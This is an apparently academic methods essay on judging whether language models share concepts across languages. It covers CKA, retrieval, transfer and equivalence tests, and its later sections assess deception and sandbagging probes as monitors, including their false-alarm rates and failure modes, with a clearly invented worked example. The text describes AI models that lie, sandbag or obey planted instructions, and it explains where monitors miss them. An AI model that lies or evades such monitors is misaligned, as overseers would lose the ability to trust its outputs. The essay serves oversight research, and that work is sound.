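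### Why transfer is a check and not the answer

Holmström and colleagues use transfer to validate the scores, but they don't treat it as the ground truth for sharing. Transfer also depends on task format, shared vocabulary between languages and how much text in the target language the model was trained on.

A raw transfer score also reflects how well the model can do the task. On the reading test, where guessing scores 0.25, BLOOM-560M scored 0.316 in English and 0.323 in French, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.611 and 0.498. Qwen3-8B is clearly better in French, even though its accuracy was lower there than in English. BLOOM-560M showed no such drop because it had hardly learned the task in English. Some of ILO's correlation with transfer may therefore come from more capable models scoring higher on both. Controlling for the number of parameters removes only part of this effect, since models of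 equal size can differ greatly in training.

Correlations also can't show that more sharing would improve transfer. In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) tested whether it would by training XLM-R, a small multilingual model, to bring translations closer together. They then taught it tasks in English and tested it in nine other languages. When they aligned whole sentences, froze the model and trained only a classifier on top, accuracy on topic classification rose by 0.10 to 0.15. When they fine-tuned the whole model instead, accuracy changed by at most 0.01. On labelling parts of speech with the frozen model, the same alignment methods had effects ranging from a loss of 0.04 to a gain of 0.07.

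Most gains in alignment in this experiment were small, below 0.02 in cosine similarity, partly because pairs such as Spanish and English started near 0.98. Larger gains might have had more effect. Even so, a researcher who used only one of these tests would have reached a different conclusion about whether better alignment helps.

### Twelve African languages

In *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) asked which score would help someone choose a source language for training. They ran 816 transfer experiments with three multilingual models, twelve African languages and three tasks: finding names in text, labelling parts of speech and classifying sentiment. For each model and task, they correlated five similarity scores with how well training transferred from one language to another.

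The average correlation was only 0.10 for CKA, compared with 0.41 for the *cosine gap* (the mean cosine similarity of translations minus that of all sentence pairs). It was 0.40 for retrieval, with or without a correction for sentences that are close to everything. In the best case, which was finding names with the model AfriBERTa, the cosine gap identified the best source language for half of the targets, against 9% for a random choice. For sentiment with another model, Serengeti, it did slightly worse than random.

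On the task of finding names, the correlation between cosine gap and transfer was positive within each of the three models (0.60, 0.37 and 0.51), but −0.18 when Idris and colleagues pooled them. AfriBERTa had the largest average gap (0.035) and the worst transfer, while Serengeti had a gap of only 0.004 and transferred much better. The likely cause is anisotropy, because cosines differ less when a model's embeddings lie in a narrower cone. A gap of 0.01 can therefore be large in one model and small in another.

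For the first two tasks, distance in the family tree of languages predicted transfer nearly as well as the cosine gap, even though it uses no information from the model. Its average correlation with transfer was 0.44 (ignoring the sign), against 0.50 for the cosine gap. A similarity score could therefore predict transfer moderately well just by reflecting which languages are related, so a correlation of this size doesn't establish that the score measures a shared representation.

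### When CKA does track transfer

Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a more favourable result for CKA in *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*. They prompted six models, each with up to four billion parameters, with four solved examples in one language and then a question in another. CKA between the two languages correlated with performance much more strongly than linguistic similarity did, although the strength varied by task and model.

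| Study | What the correlation compares | How the model learned the task | Result for CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holmström and colleagues | Different models | Fine-tuning on English | 0.14 |
| Holmström and colleagues | Languages within one model, by CKA with English | Fine-tuning on English | 0.47 (median) |
| Idris and colleagues | Language pairs within one model | Fine-tuning on the source language | 0.10 (mean) |
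| Philippy and colleagues | Language pairs within one model | Examples in the prompt | Well above linguistic similarity, but variable |

The first two rows differ because one compares models and the other compares languages within a model. Models differ in width, effective dimension and anisotropy, which all affect CKA and vary much less between languages within one model. So CKA can be nearly useless for ranking models and still help show which languages a given model handles alike.

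Alignment with English also matters when English is the training language. In the within-model comparison, the median correlation was 0.32 for CKA averaged over all of a language's pairs and 0.47 for CKA with English alone. After Holmström and colleagues controlled for each model's overall transfer and for vocabulary shared with English, the pooled correlations were 0.11 and 0.36, respectively. Al Ali and colleagues tested 27 other combinations of measure and pooling method on 44 languages. The best alignment score with English correlated with topic classification at 0.68 to 0.97, depending on the model. The best combination changed between models and tasks, and selecting the best of 27 makes its correlation look higher than it would be on new data.

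Neither point explains why Idris and Philippy disagree. Both studies compared language pairs within a model, included the training or example language in the comparison, and computed CKA on sentence averages from the last layer. But Idris and colleagues fine-tuned encoders, which learn by filling in missing words, whereas Philippy and colleagues used models that predict the next word, without changing their weights. The use of encoders can't be the whole explanation, because Idris and colleagues cite an earlier study in which CKA tracked transfer in multilingual BERT, which is also an encoder.

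Training coverage is another possible explanation. Serengeti is the only one of the three African models whose training text included all twelve languages, and the only one in which CKA had a significant correlation with transfer (0.38 on two tasks). With only three models, this may be a coincidence. An experiment that varied one factor at a time could show whether training coverage is the cause.

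CKA gives the same value in both directions, but transfer in Philippy and colleagues' data depended heavily on direction. Languages that did well as targets, such as English and Spanish, tended to be poor sources, with a correlation of −0.93 between the two roles. CKA therefore can't predict which direction will work better. It also failed to predict how often a model answered in the wrong language, with every correlation below 0.3.

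### Two models with no weights in common

The clearest limit on CKA is that it can be high between models that can't share a component. The single-language models of Zhou and colleagues had separate weights and vocabularies, and an audit found at most 0.1% English in the other languages' training text. CKA between them, with later tokens weighted more heavily, still averaged 0.78 for translations and 0.17 for shuffled ones. For five larger models from different research groups, each for a different language, the averages were 0.71 for translations and 0.18 for shuffled ones.

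The small models scored 0.72 with plain sentence averages, near the top of the range for Holmström and colleagues' 21 multilingual models. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different layers and languages. But an English model and a French model share no neurons, features or directions, so a score of 0.78 between them reflects only a similar arrangement of sentences. An equally high score within one multilingual model therefore can't by itself show that English and French use the same component.

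When Zhou and colleagues searched for each sentence's translation in the other model's activations, they found it 0.2% of the time, which is close to chance. After they fitted the best rotation between the two models, they found it 88.7% of the time. CKA was 0.713 both before and after. Rotation therefore changed retrieval but not CKA in real networks, as it did with the four invented sentences in the rotated square.

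The rotation also worked in an intervention. Zhou and colleagues took the English model's activation for a country, rotated it and inserted it into another model's prompt about a different country's capital. In German, this made the inserted country's capital more probable in 85% of cases, compared with 98% for the German model's own activation and about 50% for random activations. Across the five target languages, the figure ranged from 66% to 85%, though these results are somewhat inflated because the starting layer was chosen to suit each language. Without the rotation, the results were below 50%. The similar arrangement is therefore real, and one model can use the other's activations, but only after they are rotated.

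Pairs of monolingual models are a good control for other measures too. If a measure scores high on them, its scores can't be evidence of a common carrier. Retrieval without a rotation passes this test, and ILO should too, since activations from separate networks are unlikely to mix. Neuron-wise correlation with absolute values might fail, because if one strong signal, such as sentence length, drives most neurons in both models, almost any two neurons will correlate, either positively or negatively.

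### What agreement and disagreement license

Agreement between measures is most informative when they have different weaknesses. CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance all ignore rotation, so all three would probably score high on Zhou and colleagues' models, and their agreement would be little extra evidence for a common carrier. In Holmström and colleagues' data, Qwen3-8B scores well above OPT-6.7B on neuron-wise correlation, ILO and transfer. This justifies the claim that languages overlap more in Qwen3-8B as a whole, but not that Qwen3-8B has one direction for smallness, because none of the three measures is specific to a particular concept.

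When measures disagree, the pattern often suggests a cause and a way to check it.

| Pattern | Likely reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| High CKA, retrieval near chance | Same arrangement in different directions | Fit a rotation and repeat the retrieval |
| High mixture score, nearly all variance in two directions | The score has discarded the language information | Probe the remaining directions for language |
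| High ILO, poor retrieval | Languages mix, but neighbours differ in meaning | Inspect the neighbours, starting with punctuation |
| Low similarity, good transfer | The task uses a small part of the activation | Test a frozen probe for the concept |
| High similarity, poor transfer | The similar part doesn't carry the concept, or the model doesn't use it | Probe for the concept, then intervene |

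When measures disagree, it is better to choose one based on the claim being tested, before computing any correlation with behaviour. Keeping whichever score best matches transfer favours lucky results, just as reporting only the best layer does, and transfer is then no longer an independent check. If researchers must use transfer to choose between measures, they should make that choice on one group of models and test the claim on another.

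## Setting a threshold and wording the claim

After choosing a measure, a researcher still has to decide how high a score must be to support a given claim. The cut-off can be based on convention, a chance distribution, a position between a floor and a ceiling, or the consequences of errors in use. Cut-offs with different bases support different conclusions, so a score can pass one and fail another without contradiction.

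### Where a cut-off comes from

A conventional threshold is one that other studies have used, such as the cosine of 0.7 for matching features, which later studies carried over from GPT-2 to other models. Earlier use alone doesn't justify the threshold, because the meaning of a given value depends on the measure and the data. But if researchers adopt a convention before they have results, it stops them from moving the cut-off to suit those results.

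A chance distribution, from shuffled pairs or shuffled labels, can justify the claim that two contexts are related, but it can't show how closely. With 10,000 sentence pairs, a correlation of 0.02 between a neuron's activity in English and in French passes a one-sided test at the 5% level, since the critical value is about $1.645/\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or 0.016, but it accounts for only 0.04% of the variance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which introduced the calibrated score, states that similarity has no true scale to check against, and limits its conclusions to whether there is evidence of convergence.

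A claim about how much a concept is shared should come with a floor and a ceiling, because a percentage can't be interpreted without them. For sandbagging, Yoo and Skapars reported that a score of 0.662 covers 25% of the distance from the original probe (0.606) to the search that used target labels (0.832). It would be equally correct to say that the same score covers 44% of the distance from guessing to a native probe (0.869).

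Mislabelled test data lower the ceiling. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels in each class is wrong, and the errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores, a detector with a true AUROC of $A$ will score

$$0.5+(1-2\epsilon)(A-0.5)$$

on average, so a perfect detector scores $1-\epsilon$. This matters for lies, which are hard to label. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected lies from open models in 12 settings and had GPT-5 recheck the labels with full information about each case. About 25% of the labels changed. If a quarter of the labels in each class really had been wrong, no detector could have been expected to score above 0.75 on them.

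Whether using a monitor is justified depends on the cost of errors, whatever the monitor turns out to detect. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives the example of a system that drafts replies to customers, where a missed bad reply costs \$50 and an unnecessary review costs \$0.42. If a reply has a probability $p$ of being bad, reviewing it pays when $50p>0.42(1-p)$, or when $p$ is above about 0.8%. If a false alarm also cost \$50, perhaps because it suspended the customer's account, $p$ would have to exceed 50%. The best cut-off for the same monitor would then be far higher, even though the model hadn't changed.

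### Testing for a small difference

To call a concept "shared" across two contexts is to claim that the contexts differ too little to matter. A test against chance doesn't establish this, because it can only reject the hypothesis that they have nothing in common. An English probe that scores 0.60 on 5,000 French sentences easily passes such a test, even if a French probe scores 0.95 on the same sentences.

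Finding no significant difference between contexts doesn't show that a model shares a concept across them, because a test with a small enough sample will miss almost any difference. This mistake is common. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim on a non-significant result.

*Equivalence testing* reverses the burden of proof. Drug regulators needed it because the maker of a generic drug has to show that the body absorbs it about as well as the original. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, set out what became the standard method. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference between two contexts, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference that would not matter, fixed in advance. The hypotheses are

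$$H_0:\ \Delta\le-\delta\ \text{ or }\ \Delta\ge\delta\qquad\qquad H_1:\ -\delta<\Delta<\delta$$

The researcher tests $\Delta\le-\delta$ and $\Delta\ge\delta$ separately, each at the 5% level, and concludes that the contexts are equivalent only after rejecting both. This gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% in one tail. If the interval crosses either margin, the study has not shown equivalence, but this by itself does not show that the contexts differ.

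Schuirmann compared this with the older practice of finding no significant difference in a study whose estimated power was at least 80%. Suppose the margin is 20 units, the observed difference between two drugs is 10 and there are 10 degrees of freedom. The older method declares the drugs equivalent when the standard error is 6 but not when it is 2, even though the second study is more precise. The 90% intervals give sensible results. The less precise study's interval runs from −0.9 to 20.9, which crosses the margin, and the more precise study's runs from 6.4 to 13.6, which stays within it. The older method's error rate also differed from what its users believed. With 40 degrees of freedom, the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence ranged from almost zero to 9.6%, depending on the study's precision.

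Lakens recommends running both kinds of test, which gives four possible results.

| | 90% interval inside the margins | 90% interval crosses a margin |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval excludes zero | A real difference, too small to matter | A real difference that may matter |
| 95% interval includes zero | No detectable difference, and none large enough to matter | Undetermined |

Probe transfer needs only one margin, $\delta$, because a transferred probe that beats the native one is not evidence against sharing. Let $g$ be the native probe's AUROC minus the transferred probe's. The contexts pass if the upper end of the 90% interval for $g$ is below $\delta$. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, the average gap on Hinglish was 0.043 for English-trained probes and −0.017 for Hindi-trained ones. Both averages are below a margin of 0.05, but the English-trained probes would pass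 only if the interval extended less than 0.007 above their average, which would take a very large test set.

Choosing the margin requires knowing what the result will be used for. Schuirmann assigns that choice to experts in medicine and biopharmaceutics, and explicitly not to the statistician. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis use the smallest effect their sample could reliably detect, and asks them to state the margin in the abstract whenever they claim equivalence there. That fallback is poorly suited to claims of sharing, because a smaller sample would result in a wider margin. Narrower margins require larger samples. If two group means are equal, a researcher needs about 191 observations per group to have an 80% chance of showing that they are within 0.3 standard deviations of each other, and 1,713 per group to show that they are within 0.1.

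### What the interval has to include

An interval reflects only the kinds of variation included in its calculation. To account for variation across inputs, researchers usually use the bootstrap, drawing items at random with replacement, recomputing the score and repeating this thousands of times. Each draw should take a whole item, with its translations and its true and false versions, because treating these versions as separate observations makes the interval too narrow.

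Estimating the variation between training seeds requires repeated training runs. Jayabahu reports a truth probe's AUROC as 0.006 ± 0.005 over three training runs, and notes that the range shows the spread of those runs, not a confidence interval. If the standard error over inputs is 0.02 and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03, the average over three seeds has a combined standard error of about $\sqrt{0.02^2+0.03^2/3}$, or 0.026. This figure is rough because it is based on so few seeds.

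The wording of the training prompts can matter more than either. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the instruction given to the model while collecting a deception probe's training data explains about 70% of the variation in the probe's performance. An interval computed from a single instruction omits this variation, so a study needs several instructions. Layers are not a random sample, so the researcher should choose one on separate data and also report the scores for all the others.

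A confidence interval accounts for sampling error, but it can't correct for a bad comparison. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained detectors on text embeddings to catch sandbagging. The detectors caught 89% of the deception (95% interval 82% to 94%) when the deceptive and honest texts came from a mixture of models, but only 2% (0% to 8%) when both came from the same model. They had learned to recognize which model wrote the text, so the first interval was far from the rate at which they caught deception when model identity couldn't help them.

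When a result depends on a cut-off, as with matched features, it's better to report results for a range of cut-offs than to defend one. For equivalence, researchers can report the upper end of the interval for $g$, which is the smallest margin the data would support. Readers who disagree with the chosen margin can then apply their own. Researchers still need to name a margin beforehand, because otherwise they could pick one that their data satisfy.

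### What a transfer score means for a monitor

Suppose a probe's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in both classes, with a mean of 0 for honest answers and $d$ for lies. By the formula used earlier for probes, AUROC is then $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$, so $d=\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC})$. A cut-off that flags 1% of honest answers sits at 2.33. The fraction of lies above it is

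$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC})-2.33\right)$$

For an AUROC of 0.90, $d$ is 1.81, and the monitor catches 30% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie, then in 100,000 answers it catches 30 of the 100 lies and flags 999 of the 99,900 honest answers, so only about 3% of the answers it flags are lies.

| AUROC | Lies caught at a 1% false-alarm rate | True alarms, if 1 case in 1,000 is a lie |
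|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 13% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 8% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 9% |

The last column barely rises because even a monitor that caught every lie would have only 100 true alarms among 1,099. For rare events, the false-alarm rate has to be lower. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 catches 58% of lies, and 37% of its alarms are true. A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 catches only 10% of lies at that rate.

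The table also affects the choice of margin, because a loss in AUROC between languages that may seem small in a paper about shared concepts can greatly reduce detection. If the native probe scores 0.99 and the transferred one 0.94, detection at a 1% false-alarm rate falls from 83% to 45%.

Real scores aren't normal, so the formula is only a guide. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, measured detection directly. One monitor, which combined activations with text, had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of high-stakes requests at a cut-off set to allow 5% false alarms. Another used an AI agent's activations, taken just after the agent encountered a planted instruction, to predict whether the agent would obey it. Its AUROC was 0.922 over single attempts. At a cut-off with the same 5% allowance, applied to sets of ten attempts, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed.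 Gao also found that changing how a refusal monitor was trained could lower its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 while raising detection from 78% to 81% and reducing false alarms. That comparison was exploratory, but it shows that a higher AUROC doesn't always mean a better monitor.

If a monitor checks a task at ten points and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The false-alarm rate therefore has to refer to whatever a person will review, such as a whole task.

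Setting a strict cut-off also takes more honest examples than many studies have. Suppose a researcher places the cut-off at the highest score among $m$ independent honest cases. The chance that all $m$ fall below a level that a fraction $\alpha$ of honest cases exceed is $(1-\alpha)^m$. For 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$, this must be no more than 0.05, which gives

$$m\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

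Certifying a cut-off takes 59 independent honest cases for a 5% false-alarm rate, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. One of Gao's monitors had an AUROC of 0.874 but only 23 such cases, too few to certify any cut-off at 10%. The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. In the test with planted instructions, cut-offs meant to give 10% false alarms gave 19% to 20%.

Small errors in setting the threshold can change a headline result. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to reproduce a well-known deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which had reportedly detected 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. The released code set the threshold using pooled scores of single tokens, although the method scores a response by its average over tokens. With the threshold corrected, the probe detected 73.2% of lies.

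How good a monitor has to be depends on what people will do with it. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors will be one of several useful tools in an audit, from a "strong hope", that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. On models trained to lie, the same type of probe had an AUROC of 0.75, down from 0.91 on lies told under instruction. That leaves some signal for an audit, but they judge the strong hope far out of reach. An AUROC of 0.90 in a new language can be good evidence that a direction carries over but still be too low for a monitor that blocks requests automatically. It may be enough where alarms are cheap to review. At the prices in the customer-service example, alarms would be worth checking even if only 3% of them were right.

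### An invented case from start to finish

Does a deception probe trained on English instructed lies reflect a concept that the model also uses for spontaneous lies in French? Nyoma tested transfer between languages, but not to spontaneous lies. A probe trained on English lies about capital cities scored 1.000 on Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German ones, even after padding made the honest prompts as long as the deceptive ones. Because every lie was instructed, the probe may have detected the instruction. Adding the probe's direction to honest runs produced a plausible lie in none of eight cases, and subtracting it from deceptive runs restored the truth in none of eight. A looser criterion, which accepted any answer without the correct word, had given eight out of eight because the steered model wrote things like "Harmony" when the correct answer was "Mercury". With only eight cases, a result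 of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to 31%.

The numbers in the rest of this example are invented. Moving from instructed lies in English to spontaneous lies in French changes both the language and the kind of lie, so the researchers also test each change separately. The honest answers follow the same prompts as the lies and include sincere mistakes, so that neither the template nor falsehood alone is enough to identify the lies. Before looking at any test results, the researchers choose a layer using separate data and set the margin for $g$ at 0.05.

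| Test set | Frozen English probe | Native probe | Gap $g$ and 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, instructed | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) |
| English, spontaneous | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.10) |
| French, spontaneous | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.11) |

For instructed lies, the upper end of the gap's interval is below the 0.05 margin, so the English probe is about as good in French as a French one. For spontaneous lies, the gap is clearly above zero and its interval crosses the margin. Most of the loss comes from changing the kind of lie, since changing the language adds little. This is plausible given that Hopkins and colleagues' detectors scored 0.95 on the kinds of lie in their training data and only 0.70 to 0.75 on others.

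The researchers then run two more tests on the French spontaneous lies. They list the 100 dictionary features that best separate lies from honest answers in each setting and count how many appear on both lists. They also remove the English probe's direction while the model answers French prompts on which it normally lies 30% of the time.

| Measurement, French spontaneous lies | Result | Chance or control | Ceiling | Position between them |
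|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the frozen English probe | 0.84 | 0.50 (shuffled training labels) | 0.91 (native probe) | 83% |
| Features in common, out of 100 | 18 | 5 (features for hesitation) | 40 (two halves of the French data) | 37% |
| Fall in the rate of lying, in percentage points | 3 | 2 (random direction) | 24 (native direction) | 5% |

The AUROC of 0.84 is well above chance, since 95% of the probes trained on shuffled labels score below 0.57. The feature count is also repeatable, staying between 15 and 21 across five dictionaries. The transfer and intervention results conflict, however. The English direction detects French lies nearly as well as the French direction does, but removing it has almost no effect on the model's lying in French. The English direction probably tracks something that accompanies lying in both languages but does little to produce it in French. The model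 might instead be compensating for the removal, but this is less likely because it did not compensate when the researchers removed the French direction.

Calling a small effect negligible requires a separate equivalence test. The researchers had decided that a difference of less than five points from a random direction would not matter. The observed difference is one point, and its 90% interval of −2 to 4 lies entirely within that margin, so the effect passes the test.

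The strongest claim this evidence supports is "In this model, a direction fitted to instructed lies in English also separates spontaneous lies from honest answers in French (AUROC 0.84, against 0.91 for a native probe), but removing it changes how often the model tells such lies by less than five percentage points compared with removing a random direction." The evidence does not support "the model has a language-independent concept of deception", because the intervention result contradicts the causal part of that claim and the test covers only two languages. Nor does it support using the probe as a monitor. If scores for lies and honest answers are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.84 means the probe catches 18% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie, only about 2% of its alarms are then correct.

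### Permitted wording and a checklist

| Evidence | Permitted wording |
|---|---|
| Similarity above the shuffled range | "The two representations are related" |
| No significant difference between contexts | "We did not detect a difference" |
| A separate probe beats its controls in each context | "The concept is readable in both contexts" |
| CKA above chance and close to a realistic ceiling | "The two contexts arrange these inputs similarly" |
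| More features in common than for mismatched concepts, in several dictionaries | "Some features track the concept in both contexts" |
| Frozen probe above its controls, gap crosses the margin | "A direction from one context partly carries over to the other" |
| Frozen probe above its controls, gap within the margin | "One direction separates the classes about equally well in both contexts" |
| Removal and transplant have similar effects in both contexts, with few side effects | "The same direction influences the output in both contexts" |
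| Detection measured at a certified cut-off, on realistic cases | "The monitor catches this fraction of cases at this false-alarm rate" |

A report of partial overlap should give:

- the claim (readable, similarly arranged, same carrier or same causal role) and the model, contexts, layer and token position it covers
- how the researchers chose and paired the inputs, and which confounds they held fixed
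- the measure's formula, including what it divides by and any centring or scaling
- the raw score with its chance level, its ceiling and how the researchers obtained each
- the margin or cut-off, the reason for it and whether they fixed it before seeing the results
- intervals that cover inputs, seeds and training prompts, with the number of independent items
- results at every layer and over a range of cut-offs
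- for features, the dictionary's size, type and sparsity, and the spread over several dictionaries
- for probes, frozen and native scores in both directions, with error rates at the original cut-off and after resetting it
- for interventions, the strength, the effect of a random direction and the side effects in each context
- for monitors, the detection rate at the intended false-alarm rate, the unit that a person reviews and the expected share of true alarms
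- every measure the researchers computed, including those that disagree with the conclusion
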